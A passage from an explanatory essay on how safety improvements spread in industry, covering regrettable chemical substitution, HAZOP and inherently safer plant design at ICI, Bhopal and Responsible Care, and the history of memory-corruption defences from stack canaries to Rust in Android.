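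The switch was still a large improvement. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the Montreal Protocol with ending 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Those chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases, so products that switched to HFCs had already been contributing to warming.

Chemists call replacing one hazard with a similar or new one "regrettable substitution". In the standard example, manufacturers replaced bisphenol A, a compound used in food and drink cans, with bisphenol S, which turned out to mimic the hormone oestrogen just as much and to be as toxic to embryos.

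Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Directed Technical Change*, examined whether bans generally have this result. They studied the Stockholm Convention, a treaty that took effect in 2004 and banned or restricted 12 persistent organic pollutants, including PCBs, DDT and several other pesticides. These compounds are highly toxic, remain in the environment for a very long time and build up in living things.

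The researchers used a database that classifies chemicals by structure and function to find 283 chemicals that were closely related to the banned ones but not covered by the treaty. They then collected 92,760 patent applications, filed between 1965 and 2014, that used any of these chemicals as an ingredient. Grouping filings of the same invention in different countries left 21,305 inventions.

Next they used software to predict each compound's properties from its structure. They called 3,943 inventions "regrettable" because each contained at least one compound that was persistent, accumulated in organisms and was toxic. A compound counted as toxic if it could cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or poison aquatic life. They called 11,624 inventions "safer" because none of their compounds had any of these properties. They left the rest out of the main analysis.

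Patenting of all kinds grew over these decades, so an increase in regrettable inventions after 2004 would prove little by itself. The researchers therefore compared them with 5,323 safer inventions from unrelated fields of technology, which the treaty was unlikely to affect. After 2004, the yearly number of regrettable inventions per chemical and patent office rose by 2.74 more than in the comparison group, an increase of about 150 percent over the pre-treaty average of 1.83. In the United States the increase was 135 percent. The result held when the researchers left out DDT, excluded the years between the treaty's signature and its start, or used a stricter definition of "regrettable".

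The differences between chemicals make it more likely that the treaty caused the increase. Regrettable relatives of the insecticide dieldrin rose by 401 percent, while those of dioxins and furans rose by only 12 percent. Dioxins and furans are unwanted by-products of manufacturing and burning, so nobody needs a substitute for them.

Biggi and colleagues concluded that the treaty had encouraged regrettable chemicals instead of steering research toward safer ones. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. The comparison group contains only safer inventions from unrelated fields, which leaves out about 6,300 safer inventions in fields where regrettable ones were common. Safer replacements would most likely be among the omitted inventions. The number of safer inventions also rose over the period, so the treaty may have encouraged both kinds.

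This study also uses the term "substitute" loosely. It counts about 93 percent of the inventions as relatives of chlordane, a pesticide used against termites, and attributes 345 regrettable ones to the tyre maker Goodyear, which was probably not developing termite pesticides. The patented products may never have been sold. The toxicity figures are predictions, though the study includes only those that the software rated highly reliable.

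The largest patent holders were established companies such as Ciba, Dow, ExxonMobil and BASF, and all of them had patents on both regrettable and safer inventions. Dow had 487 regrettable inventions and 741 safer ones. The study did not sort companies into incumbents and entrants, so it cannot show which group produced the better substitutes. But its explanation for the regrettable substitutes is close to Ashford's idea of rigidity. Chemists tend to develop variants of compounds they know, and companies prefer products that their existing plants can make. A company can also technically comply with a ban by switching to a similar chemical that is not on the list.

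Ashford and Heaton recommended in 1979 that regulators restrict whole classes of chemicals rather than single substances, to push companies harder to change. A class rule would have covered many of the close relatives that Biggi and colleagues counted. It would not have covered HFCs, because the ozone rules had no reason to restrict any class that included them. To stop HFCs, regulators would have needed to test substitutes for harms other than the one that prompted the ban.

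## Hazard studies and safer plant design in the chemical industry

Chemical companies can also reduce harm by changing how they design and run their plants, whether or not a ban forces them to change what they make. The best-known method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a small team goes through the drawings of a plant and asks what would happen if each part did not behave as intended. ICI, the British CFC maker, developed it in the 1960s. Established firms deserve more credit for HAZOP than for any of the earlier innovations, since they invented it, used it first and taught it to their competitors.

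### Large plants and late start-ups

In the 1960s ICI was building much larger plants than before, and some of them worked badly. According to Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018), one plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. The new plants also ran at higher temperatures, so leaks did more damage. ICI measured the danger by its fatal accident rate, the number of deaths per 100 million working hours, which is roughly the number of deaths at work among 1,000 people over their whole careers. Trevor Kletz, a production manager who became a safety adviser at ICI in 1968, recalled in *How We Changed the Safety Culture* (2006) that the rate for fires, explosions and toxic leaks rose from about 1.4 in 1960 to 4 in 1969.

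HAZOP grew out of "method study", which examines a job by questioning every step in it. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes how three people at ICI spent three days a week for four months applying this approach to the design of a phenol plant. Crawley dates that work to 1964 and the first trial of the full method to 1968. Accounts differ on which ICI employees deserve the credit. Crawley names Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell, while Chemical Processing's *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety* names the engineer Bert Lawley and adds that Kletz, also of ICI, denied being the inventor, though many people assume he was.

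### How a study works

A HAZOP team usually includes people who designed the plant and people who will run it, with a leader and a note-taker. They divide the drawings into sections, such as a single pipe, and state what each section should do. They then combine a guide word, such as "no" or "more", with a quantity, such as flow or temperature, to describe a deviation. For each deviation they look for possible causes, work out the consequences and decide whether the existing protection is good enough. If it isn't, they record an action and track it until it is complete. The leader should prompt the others without supplying answers, even after seeing the same fault elsewhere.

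Suppose a pump sends five tonnes of liquid an hour from a storage tank, at ordinary pressure, to a reactor at ten times that pressure. The liquid reacts with a gas and also keeps the reactor cool. The feed line has a control valve that sets the flow and a non-return valve that should let liquid pass in only one direction.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
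| No | No liquid reaches the reactor | The tank is empty, the pump stops or someone leaves a valve shut | Gas keeps entering and the reactor overheats | Fit a low-flow alarm that also shuts off the gas |
| More | More than five tonnes an hour flows | The control valve sticks open | The reactor overfills and liquid enters the vent pipe | Fit a separate high-level switch that stops the pump |
| Reverse | The reactor's contents flow back to the tank | The pump stops and the non-return valve fails | High-pressure gas bursts the tank | Add a second non-return valve of a different type and inspect both regularly |

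A stopped pump appears under both "no" and "reverse", but leads to a different accident in each case. An engineer who asked only what would happen if the pump stopped might think of the overheating reactor and miss the other accident.

The last row resembles a real incident described in a 1977 ICI newsletter and reprinted in Kletz's *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?* (2008). A non-return valve failed when a pump stopped, and gas at 25 times atmospheric pressure flowed back up a liquid line. It spun the pump and its motor backwards so fast that the motor could not be repaired. The newsletter recommended regular inspection where such a failure could be serious, and suggested considering two valves of different types, so that the same fault would be less likely to disable both.

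### What the studies cost and achieved

A HAZOP takes a lot of skilled people's time. At ICI's Australian subsidiary, the study of a new plant for a livestock medicine took two days a week for nine months. *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers that draws on former staff's recollections, reports that the plant worked from its first day. Its predecessor had taken more than three months to start up.

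The same history describes a polypropylene plant whose design ICI Australia bought in 1977 and studied for about 12 months. The plant started up without process problems. An American company that bought the same design and skipped the HAZOP started 18 months late and had great difficulty making a saleable product. This compares only two plants, the account comes from ICI's side, and the American company may have had other problems. But it suggests why even a company that cared little about accidents would pay for the studies. A HAZOP also finds faults that would stop production, so the company that pays for it gets much of the benefit, whereas table saw makers had no such reward for fitting a blade brake.

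The fatal accident rate from fires, explosions and leaks at ICI fell to about 0.2 by the end of the 1970s, a twentieth of its peak. HAZOP was only one of several changes. Kletz's group, which never had more than eight people, also audited how workers prepared equipment for maintenance, estimated which jobs were the most dangerous and held weekly discussions of past accidents. Kletz credited the company's practice of choosing the right people and leaving them free to act.

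Crawley writes that as HAZOP spread in the 1980s, many companies treated it as a formality and did not finish studies or follow up the recommended actions. Some study leaders had only a few days' experience, and teams wasted time applying every guide word to every quantity, even when the combination was meaningless.

### Dow's index

Dow, an American chemical company, first issued its Fire and Explosion Index, a system for scoring hazards, in 1964. Users start with a number for how readily a material burns or reacts, then increase it by adding "penalties" for hazards in the process, such as high pressure. If the material scores 16, and the penalties produce multipliers of 1.5 for general hazards and 2.5 for special ones, the index is 16 × 1.5 × 2.5, or 60. Users can then estimate how much damage a fire or explosion would do. According to AIChE's *Dow's Fire & Explosion Index Hazard Classification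 Guide* (1994), the system applies to units with at least about 1,000 pounds of flammable or reactive material.

Dow's index helps a company decide which parts of a plant deserve the most attention, but it cannot identify a particular valve that might fail. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) can, but it takes far longer. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers published Dow's guide for other companies to use, with editions in 1973 and 1994.

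### Why the plants' owners led

ICI had strong reasons to act. Fires killed people in Kletz's division in 1965, 1966 and 1967, after which the board decided that safety needed someone with technical experience of the plants. The company bore the cost of the damage and lost production, and it had the drawings, the accident reports and the operators who knew how the equipment behaved in practice.

An outsider would have had little to sell, because a HAZOP needs no special equipment and a competitor that has read the instructions can do its own. A HAZOP also requires access to the plant's designs and staff, which a newcomer would not have. The replacement effect did not discourage ICI, because the method did not displace anything it sold. ICI Australia began selling safety consulting to other companies in the 1980s, but by then it had a reputation from its own plants.

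ICI had the data, but that was not enough to prevent similar accidents. The company treated the first serious fire in each division as an isolated event, and only the third convinced people that something was fundamentally wrong. Many accidents in the 1960s closely resembled ones from ten or more years earlier. Investigators had written reports on the earlier accidents, but the reports sat in files and most of the people who remembered them had moved on.

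### Why ICI helped its competitors

In 1968 Kletz started a monthly safety newsletter and sent it to about 30 colleagues. By the mid-1970s about 2,500 copies were going out, many of them to other companies, universities and regulators. The Institution of Chemical Engineers offered the first HAZOP course outside ICI in 1974, with ICI tutors. The course took place shortly after an explosion at Flixborough, in the north of England, and was fully booked. In 1977 the British chemical industry's trade association published a guide to the method, which Lihou (1990) traces to a report by two members of ICI's pharmaceuticals division.

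ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.94*, from December 1976, gave the company's reasons for sharing safety information. ICI felt a moral obligation to prevent injuries wherever people worked, and other companies sent accident reports in return. It also spent more on safety than some of its competitors, and hoped that telling them about its methods would encourage them to spend as much, which would reduce its cost disadvantage.

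Kletz's later accounts add that the public sees the chemical industry as one, so an accident at one company harms all the others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found support for this in American data. The harm that one firm's accident did to other chemical firms increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the industry set up a programme to regulate itself.

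Kletz left out where each accident had happened, which made sharing easier because it protected colleagues and other companies from embarrassment. It probably also made them more willing to report mistakes.

### Flixborough and inherently safer design

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough killed 28 people. NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* explains that temporary piping between two reactors failed and released 40 tons of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, as vapour. Many more people would have died if it had not been a Saturday.

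The Flixborough accident drew attention to the danger of modifying a plant without a proper review. A study of the original design could not have caught a pipe that the company added later. Turney (2014) points out in *Flixborough* that HAZOP was already well established inside ICI. The disaster therefore helped to spread the method but did not inspire it.

Kletz drew a more radical conclusion. HAZOP takes the design largely as given and looks for ways it could go wrong, whereas he asked why the plant needed so much flammable liquid in the first place. In 1977 he gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which argued that engineers should remove hazards where they could instead of adding equipment to control them. This approach became known as inherently safer design. Engineers now usually divide it into four strategies:

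- **Minimise:** keep less of the hazardous material.
- **Substitute:** use a safer one. ICI Australia's livestock medicine plant, for example, stopped using a carcinogen as a raw material.
- **Moderate:** use the material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. Alfred Nobel did this in 1867 when he made dynamite by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert solid.
- **Simplify:** design the plant so that there are fewer things to go wrong.

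Murphy and Ackroyd apply the same thinking to the accident itself in *Flixborough 50 Years On*. The damage would have been much smaller if the plant had held less cyclohexane or kept it below its normal boiling point, so that less of it turned to vapour when it escaped.

Kletz found inherently safer design much harder to sell than HAZOP. One reason is that a company can add an alarm to an existing plant fairly cheaply, but it often has to rebuild the plant to reduce the amount of material it holds. Suppose an ordinary plant and an inherently safer one each cost 50 to build, and the safer one saves 5 a year because it is smaller and simpler. A company that is about to build gains 5 a year at no extra cost. A company that already has the ordinary plant must spend 50 to get the same 5, so it will probably wait until the old plant wears out. This resembles the replacement effect, except that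 the company is protecting a plant instead of a product. In principle this favours a new entrant, which has no old plant, but an incumbent that is expanding has the same opportunity.

### Bhopal

In December 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The company used the chemical to make another product and did not need to store it. Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety* argues that if the plant had used the chemical as soon as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

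Many companies reduced or eliminated such stocks within a year. ICI Australia, for example, held 10,000 litres of the same chemical ten years after Flixborough, even though Kletz had worked for its parent company. It suspended processing, carried out a full HAZOP and turned the stock into a saleable product by 1986. Companies could evidently have made some of these changes much earlier without rebuilding their plants, so the cost of replacing old equipment explains only part of the delay.

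### Responsible Care

Bhopal also damaged the whole industry's reputation. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all members had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

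The researchers studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then scored each plant by how far its yearly emissions were above or below those expected for its size and line of business. The sample included 130 member companies of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, which owned about a third of the plants.

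Members tended to be dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test is weak because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it.

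Emissions are also a poor measure of the risk of another Bhopal, because routine pollution and major accidents have different causes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and reached a more favourable conclusion about the programme. Because companies chose whether to join, the researchers estimated its effect using regulatory pressure over pollution, which influenced that choice. Their result depends on this pressure affecting accidents only through the decision to join.

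King and Lenox thought that self-regulation needed informed outsiders who could impose penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's programme, whose organisers twice gave their own assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. Certification without penalties may not be enough, or serious accidents may be too rare for the study to detect a modest improvement.

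### What regulation added

The emissions reports that King and Lenox used came from an American law passed after Bhopal, which required companies to disclose toxic releases from 1987. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required plants with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards, and listed HAZOP among the acceptable methods. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with rules that also required plans to prevent accidental releases and to coordinate with local emergency services. These mandates required the remaining companies to do what the more careful ones already did, but did not force anyone to invent new technology.

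Regulators have been slower to require inherently safer design. In 2024 the EPA ordered many refineries and chemical plants to look for safer alternatives to their existing processes. In February 2026 it proposed to drop that duty for existing plants, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) lists reducing the burden on companies and bringing the agency's rules closer to OSHA's among the EPA's stated aims. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in 2026.

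## Defences against memory-corruption attacks in software

In the 1990s attackers began to take over computers on a large scale by exploiting a programming error that engineers had known about for decades. No law required software makers to guard against it. Academics and volunteers devised most of the defences, and Microsoft then brought them to a mass market through Windows, which ran most of the world's personal computers.

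### Twelve bytes in an eight-byte space

Most operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, programming languages that give the programmer direct control over memory. A program in either language sets aside a fixed-size block of memory for each piece of data, but neither language checks that new data fits. Any extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow.

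Suppose a function, a self-contained piece of a program, asks for a user's name and sets aside eight bytes for it. The computer also stores the address of the instruction to run when the function finishes. On a 32-bit computer this "return address" takes four bytes, and in this example it comes directly after the name.

| What the user enters | Bytes 1 to 8 | Bytes 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| "Smith" | The name, with room to spare | The correct return address |
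| Twelve bytes from an attacker | The attacker's first eight bytes | The attacker's last four bytes |

When the function finishes, the processor jumps to whatever address it finds in the last four bytes. Twelve random letters would probably crash the program. An attacker instead chooses four bytes that lead to the attacker's own instructions, which can be included in the rest of a longer message. The computer runs those instructions with all the program's permissions.

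Meer (2010), in *Memory Corruption Attacks*, found the first description of such an attack in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, used a buffer overflow in the first internet worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to Crispin Cowan's retrospective *StackGuard*, attacks became common only after 1996, when Elias Levy published step-by-step instructions in the hacker magazine Phrack. Cowan, who helped to invent the first widely used defence, wrote the retrospective after joining Microsoft.

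### Canaries, locked memory and random addresses

In December 1997 Cowan announced StackGuard, which he had developed with colleagues at the Oregon Graduate Institute. Cowan, Pu and colleagues published the details in 1998. StackGuard changed the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, so that each function placed a known value just before the return address and checked it before finishing. The value was called a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas.

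In the example, memory would now hold eight bytes for the name, four for the canary and four for the return address. To overwrite the return address, an attacker has to write sixteen bytes, which also overwrites the canary. The function then detects the wrong value and stops the program. The prototype used a fixed canary, which an attacker could copy, so the team later used a random one. A random four-byte canary has about 4.3 billion possible values.

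Other programmers tried to stop the attacker's instructions from running. A name or a picture is data, so the processor never needs to execute it. In January 1997 Casper Dik wrote an optional setting for Solaris, Sun Microsystems' operating system, that made the stack (the area that holds return addresses) non-executable. In April Alexander Peslyak, a programmer known as Solar Designer, published a similar modification for the free operating system Linux. Four months later he published a way round it, which was to point the return address at useful code already in memory, such as the standard library that almost every program loads.

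PaX, a volunteer project for Linux, extended the protection from the stack to all data in October 2000. In July 2001 PaX began loading parts of each program at random addresses, so that an attacker who wanted to reuse existing code would not know where to find it. This technique is called address-space layout randomization (ASLR).

Non-executable memory and random addresses are each easier to bypass without the other. If addresses are random but data can still be executed, an attacker can put a long sequence of do-nothing instructions before the malicious ones, so that a jump to anywhere in the sequence leads to the malicious code. An attacker can reuse the program's own code if data cannot be executed but addresses are fixed. With both defences in place, the attacker has to jump to a small target at an unknown address.

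OpenBSD, a free operating system developed by volunteers who emphasise security, adopted a rule that programs could write to a piece of memory or execute it, but not both. Its May 2003 version enforced the rule on several less common processors, and the November 2003 version added ordinary PCs. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, has since claimed that it was the first system to apply such a policy on all possible platforms. isopenbsdsecu.re's *W^X*, a critical history of OpenBSD's work, says, however, that PaX already had the protection in 2000 and that the company SecureWave released a non-executable stack for Windows in January 2001.

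Outsiders could do much more in software than in the car industry, where a seat-belt maker could not add mountings to another company's cars. The source code of Linux and its compiler, GCC, was public, so anyone could change the product itself and give away the result. One intern wrote the StackGuard prototype in a few days, in fewer than 100 lines of code. PaX soon depended on a single maintainer.

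Making the defences standard was harder. On ordinary PC processors, a program could execute any memory it could read, and PaX had to work around this in software. AMD, Intel's smaller rival, added a bit to its PC processors that marks a page of memory as non-executable, and Intel followed. Many users also ran old programs that a new protection might break.

### Why Microsoft moved

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red entered Microsoft's web server software through a buffer overflow. According to Microsoft, it infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the two worms made some customers reconsider using the web server. They also led the company's compiler team to think about defences that the compiler could add automatically.

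Microsoft added a canary to its compiler in 2002, four years after Cowan's group published StackGuard. Cowan says the design is exactly the same, although people who were at Microsoft at the time told him they had developed it independently. He concluded that inventors should patent their work even if they intend to give it away. The Australian laboratory had the same problem with David Warren's flight recorder, which it had described in print before it sought a patent.

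On 15 January 2002 Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates told all employees in a memo about "Trustworthy Computing" that security now came before new features. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo with a sarcastic introduction complaining that Microsoft had taken years to make one simple change to its email program. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Trustworthy Computing as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top of the company.

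Microsoft then stopped developing Windows for two months, in February and March 2002, and had the programmers look for security flaws instead. Steve Lipner, who helped to run the effort, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Microsoft's Steve Lipner*) that it was chaotic and that the trainers were only one step ahead of the developers. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, struck in 2003, and Lipner remembered "a lot of embarrassment and a lot of customer upset". In 2004 the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, made a set of security practices compulsory for almost all the company's products.

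In the memo, Gates gave a commercial reason for the change. Microsoft was about to stake its future on .NET, a new platform for online services, and he warned that people would not use the company's other work if they did not trust it. In terms of the heater example, the worms had raised Microsoft's estimate of the chance that it would lose its market. The defences also did not displace anything Microsoft sold.

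Large customers made the threat more credible. John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, controlled a technology budget of $6 billion a year, and Microsoft was his biggest supplier. *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) reported that he had told Microsoft's executives to improve security dramatically or risk losing the Air Force as a customer. Gilligan had taken the job only two months before Gates's memo, so he was probably one critic among many at that point.

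The Air Force's later dealings with Microsoft suggest that the company's change of attitude was uneven. Gilligan was spending more on repairing Microsoft's software than on buying it, and he wanted Windows to arrive with secure settings. Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010), an opinion piece, says that Microsoft's Washington staff called this an intrusion and resisted for nearly three years, until Ballmer agreed. SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m* dates Gilligan's talks with Ballmer to the summer of 2003, which implies a shorter delay. The resulting contract was worth roughly $500 million. Lopez's Air Force news report, *New agreement will strengthen network security*, says it covered about 525,000 computers. The contract dealt with settings and repairs, so it can't directly explain the memory defences, but it shows that a big buyer could demand more secure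 software from Microsoft.

### Windows XP Service Pack 2

In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. It included the following defences, among many other changes.

| Defence | Early version | In Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | StackGuard, 1998 | In Microsoft's compiler from 2002; throughout Windows from 2004 |
| Non-executable memory | Solaris and Linux stacks, 1997; all data in PaX, 2000 | Service Pack 2, 2004 |
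| Random addresses | PaX, 2001 | A few internal structures in 2004; full version in Windows Vista, 2007 |

Cowan credits Service Pack 2 with address randomization, but the 2004 version randomized very little, as Cevik (2012) shows in *Memory Corruption Mitigations and Their Implementation Progress in Third-Party Windows Applications*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

Microsoft had to recompile much of Windows to add the canaries. According to Microsoft's *Here's why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP*, this was the main reason the update was so large. Non-executable memory had less effect at first, because it worked fully only on computers whose processors supported it. In June 2004, Redmond Channel Partner's *XP SP2--Dedicated To Security* listed AMD's Athlon and Opteron chips as supporting it and Intel's newest Pentium 4 as about to gain support.

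Compatibility was another constraint. Some legitimate programs write instructions into data memory and then run them, and non-executable memory would crash these programs. Microsoft told eWeek that the service pack would break some existing applications and that security now had to come before functionality. But it was more cautious than this about non-executable memory. *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to the update (Andersen and Abella, 2004) explains that, by default, the protection covered only Windows's own system files and programs that had opted in. Microsoft had no old product to defend, but customers valued Windows partly because it ran their old programs, and this held the company back in a similar way.

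Cowan concluded that Microsoft had beaten Linux and other free software "into mainstream adoption by several years". He worked for Microsoft when he wrote this, but he was also admitting that his own invention had spread faster through a competitor. The claim holds for canaries, which GCC did not include until version 4.1, in 2006. That version used ProPolice, which IBM's researchers in Japan had built on StackGuard. ProPolice also rearranged a function's data so that an overflow could not reach other important values, and it suited GCC's newer design better. The claim is wrong, or at least much too strong, for non-executable memory. Red Hat, the Linux company, released it in September 2004, one month after Service Pack 2.

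### Programs that left the defences off

Microsoft controlled both Windows and the compiler that many Windows programmers used, so it could offer the defences to the whole platform. A software maker often only had to change a setting and rebuild the program. Yet in July 2010 the Danish security company Secunia examined 16 popular programs from other companies and found that half used neither non-executable memory nor random addresses, according to Dark Reading's *Popular Windows Apps Reject Microsoft Security Features* (2010). The Register (2010) reported that Secunia's specialist told customers that support for the defences was "usually trivial to implement".

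Adoption improved, but gaps remained. Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP* describes a later Microsoft survey of 41 programs. Most used non-executable memory, but only about a third used random addresses. In 2012 Cevik examined 45 widely used programs, including browsers, media players and antivirus software. Most contained dozens of separate files, so Cevik checked each file.

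| Defence | Files that used it | Programs that used it in every file |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | 93% | 4 of 45 |
| Random addresses | 76% | 4 of 45 |
| Non-executable memory | 65% of main program files | 9 of 45 |

The last column matters more than the middle one because an attacker can reuse the code in a single file at a fixed address. Protection was incomplete partly because three-quarters of the programs included files from more than one company, so the maker of a program did not always control how its parts were built.

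Default settings seem to explain much of the difference in how widely the defences were used. Microsoft's compiler had added canaries automatically since 2003. Programmers had to write an extra instruction to make a program stop when it detected damage to the heap, another area of memory, and Cevik found that instruction in only 126 of 4,895 files. However, another protection that needed extra code appeared in 77 percent of files.

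Other software makers also had weaker reasons to act than Microsoft did. Buyers cannot see whether a media player uses random addresses, and a victim may never learn which program let the attacker in. Secunia thought the missing protections had become a major reason attackers were turning from Windows to other companies' programs.

Microsoft could impose non-executable memory on other software makers when there were no old programs to break. On 64-bit versions of Windows, it turned the protection on for every 64-bit program, whether or not the maker had asked for it. Programmers had to rebuild their software for 64-bit computers anyway, which removed most of the compatibility problem that had limited Service Pack 2.

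### Why the defences were not enough

Canaries, non-executable memory and random addresses make memory errors harder to exploit but do not remove them, and skilled attackers found ways round each defence. An attacker can use one flaw to read a program's memory and learn its addresses, and another to take control. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, reports that contestants broke into Google's Chrome browser four times at hacking competitions in 2012, although it had all the standard protections. *Memory Errors*, by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, found that reports of memory errors had fallen since 2007 but the number of working attacks had not.

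Researchers proposed many stronger defences, but software makers adopted few of them. Szekeres and colleagues found that the main obstacles were lost speed and incompatibility with existing programs. One experimental compiler would have stopped the twelve-byte attack by checking every use of memory in a C program, but it made programs 3 to 30 times slower. Cowan's next project, PointGuard, ran fast but could not work reliably with code compiled without it, so his team abandoned it.

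The alternative was to write programs in a language that prevents the error. Java and C# had done this for years, but they manage memory in the background while the program runs, which makes them awkward for the core of an operating system. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, does most of this work when the program is compiled. The compiler tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, and rejects any program that might use memory after releasing it. Where the compiler cannot check sizes, the program checks them as it runs, so trying to write a ninth byte into an eight-byte space stops the program instead of overwriting the return address.

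Mozilla, the small organisation behind the Firefox browser, sponsored Rust's early development. It had never sold a programming language, but it had a large browser written in C++ and kept having to fix memory errors in it. The electrical companies that developed substitutes for PCBs were in a similar position, since they needed a safer ingredient for their own products.

### Android's figures

Google adopted Rust on a much larger scale in Android, its operating system for phones. Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, because memory errors were becoming more costly and complicated to manage. According to Google, memory errors caused 76 percent of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025.

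Google did not rewrite the old code, and most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Memory-safety flaws could still fall as a share of Android's vulnerabilities because most flaws are in new code. Programmers find and fix them over time, so old code becomes safer if nobody changes it much. Google's model assumes that a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average, so a fraction e^(−t/2.5) of flaws remains after t years. Of 1,000 flaws, about 135 would be left after five years, a 7.4-fold reduction. A broader study of free software found longer lifetimes, which would make the reduction 3.4-fold.

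This helps incumbents, because a software company can get much of the benefit by changing only how it writes new code, whereas a chemical company had to rebuild an existing plant to make it inherently safer. Google also paid for tools that let Rust work alongside existing C++ code, and gave $1 million to the Rust Foundation, which supports the language.

The figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to Rust. Google counts Java and Kotlin as memory-safe languages too, and Android's own developers added very little Rust and far more C++ between 2020 and 2022. New Rust didn't match new C++ in volume until 2024. Much of the early decline must therefore have come from something else, such as Java and Kotlin, the ageing of the C++ code or Google's parallel work to make that code safer.

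A falling percentage can also mislead, because it depends on how many other flaws people find. In 2023 the number of memory errors in Android rose slightly while their share fell, because reports of all kinds were unusually high. Google says the number has otherwise been falling, which makes the trend more convincing than the percentages alone would. Google projected the 2024 figures from 27 cases by September to 36 for the year, and it published the 2025 figure before that year ended.

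A better test of Rust is the number of memory errors per line of code. By November 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because researchers have had much longer to search the C and C++ code, and Google's developers chose which parts of Android to write in Rust. But these differences cannot easily explain so large a gap. Even with 50 more undiscovered flaws, the Rust code would have about a hundredth as many per line as the C and C++ code.

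Rust also seems to have saved Google's programmers time. For medium and large changes, they withdrew Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code, and reviewing Rust took about 25 percent less time. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, though easier tasks may still have gone to Rust. If the result holds up, companies have a reason to adopt Rust even if their customers never notice the added safety, which was not true of the canary or the airbag.

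The one flaw in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in a component that reads images. About 4 percent of the Rust code uses a special mode that allows operations the compiler cannot check, some of which operating systems need to control hardware. Google caught the flaw before it reached a public release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out blocks of memory to programs, had also placed forbidden zones around the affected block. The overflow would have hit one of these zones and crashed the program, so an attacker could not have used it.

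## Syringes that prevent needlestick injuries

Google both wrote Android's code and chose the programming language, so it could adopt a safer method once it wanted one. Hospital nurses, by contrast, rarely choose the syringes they use, which mattered a great deal to the inventor of a syringe that retracts its needle.

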